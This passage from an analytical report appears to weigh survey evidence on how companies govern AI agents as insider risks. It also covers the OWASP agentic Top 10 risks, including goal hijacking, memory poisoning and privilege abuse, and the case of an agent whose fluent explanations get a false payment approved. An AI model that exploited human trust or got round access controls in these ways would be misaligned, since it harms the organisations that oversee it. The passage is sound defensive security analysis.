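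Responsibility for human insiders is no clearer. In PwC's *Insider risk* (2026), a survey of senior leaders by the firm's British practice, respondents spread ownership across risk, IT, security, HR and legal departments, and 13% said insider risk had no designated owner. PwC doesn't state the sample size, but nearly all the main percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so there may have been only 15 respondents. In that case, the 13% represents two people, and PwC's finding that 0% felt very well prepared for AI-driven insider risk is much less striking.

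Splunk's survey leaves it unclear whether most companies have settled who owns AI agents. Splunk reports in *The CISO Report 2026* (2026) that 78% of CISOs "create dedicated security teams for AI agents", which the report's download page changes to "have created". But when Splunk surveyed the 650 CISOs in July and August 2025, only 6% were using agentic AI in their security work and 39% were exploring it. If 78% already had dedicated teams, that would be about 507 CISOs, compared with 39 who were using agents in their security work.

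Some of those teams may have been overseeing agents in other departments. But the figure appears in a chapter about agents that help security staff, beside a list of worries about those agents, so some respondents may have been describing how they would manage such agents once they had them. The figure is therefore weak evidence that three quarters of companies have a team watching agents like the manufacturer's.

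Respondents to Okta's newer survey were less confident. Of these, 47% were confident of finding all their agents, 46% thought they could control what agents connect to, and 45% thought they could authorise what individual agents do. Fewer than 30% strongly agreed with any of these statements. Okta sells software for all three tasks. Its country results need particular care. Okta reports that only 12% of American CISOs feel fully aligned with their boards on AI risk, but that is about five people in a sample of about 43.

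The CISO is often held accountable for an AI agent, no matter who owns it. Ninety-six percent of the CISOs Splunk surveyed were responsible for AI governance and risk management. Help Net Security reports that 92% of respondents to Trellix's survey said their accountability for insider incidents had grown over the year, and 69% worried about their own liability. In Splunk's survey, 78% worried about personal liability for security incidents in general, up from 56% a year earlier. Few of them were using agents at the time, so agents probably don't explain most of that rise.

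Fear of liability can lead to better controls, but it can also lead to controls that mainly protect the CISO. For example, requiring a clerk to approve all 200 invoices a day would do little to stop fraud, but it would make someone other than the CISO responsible for the approvals. In Trellix's survey, 89% of companies had increased their focus on insider risk over the year, but 52% had no implemented strategy for it.

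### OWASP's list and government advice

The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, from a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, may become the most widely used public checklist for these risks. Jackson describes it as a list of risks specific to autonomous systems that use tools, with the controls needed to reduce them. The risks include goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and memory poisoning.

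Narrow, expiring credentials directly address privilege abuse and limit what an agent can do after someone hijacks its goal. OWASP also lists the exploitation of people's trust in agents, which is a good reason not to rely on approval alone, because the clerk may approve a false payment when the agent's explanation is fluent and the last thousand payments were correct. Another entry covers flaws in a supplier's components. None of the manufacturer's five controls would keep such a flaw out, though they could reduce the damage.

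Government advice on agents focuses on restricting their access to sensitive data and critical systems. The 21% of organisations in Okta's survey that use shared credentials or broad service accounts are probably not following that advice, though this depends on what those accounts can access.

Advice on insider threats has been slower to cover agents. According to the FedScoop commentary *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, CISA's 2026 *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* emphasises preventing the exploitation of authorised access and gives more attention to access control. The guide's new material on AI covers only manipulation and deception, so organisations have to work out for themselves how to apply its access principles to their agents.

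The commentary recommends three steps: continuously mapping which people and agents can reach sensitive resources, checking whether their behaviour makes sense, and dividing the network into segments so that a compromised account gives access to only a small part of it. In a segmented network, the invoice agent could reach only the mail server, the accounting system and the bank, so the factory's designs would be protected but its money would still be at risk.

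Few organisations seem to have even mapped their non-human identities to critical assets. The security firm BeyondID surveyed American IT leaders in 2025 and found that only 30% did so regularly, according to Jackson. A bulletin from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, cited in FedScoop's commentary, found that 44% of organisations had minimal or no visibility of what agents were doing.

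### Whether the ranking led to the controls

The surveys provide little evidence that companies tighten their controls because they have come to see agents as a greater threat than employees. In Arkose's sample, 97% of respondents expected a material incident and 57% had no formal controls, so at least 54% were in both groups. Because almost all respondents expected an incident, that expectation can't explain why some organisations have controls and others don't. Arkose hasn't published a comparison of controls between the 87% who considered agents the greater insider threat and the 13% who did not.

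Other results suggest that greater worry can accompany weaker safeguards. Okta's "reactive" companies, which have the weakest controls, were the most likely to be extremely worried about AI-enabled breaches (32%). They were also more likely than average to put innovation ahead of security (61% against 48%). Concern about agents was high in Darktrace's survey, but BetaNews reports that the share of organisations with a formal policy for deploying AI securely had fallen by eight percentage points in a year, to 37%.

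These rankings can't have prompted Microsoft's and Exabeam's products for agents, although earlier worries of the same kind may have. Microsoft introduced its identities for agents about seven months before Arkose's survey, and Exabeam was already selling behaviour analytics for agents when it asked visitors to its booth to rank them. Trellix found that companies were paying more attention to insider risk and that most counted agents as part of it, but it doesn't report that one led to the other.

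The best evidence linking agents to security spending comes from the Cloud Security Alliance survey for Strata. Forty percent of organisations said they were increasing their identity and security budgets to accommodate agents, 34% had a dedicated budget line, and 22% were moving money from other areas of security. Respondents didn't say that agents worried them more than employees, though, and a company that adds agents needs more identity software however it ranks the threat.
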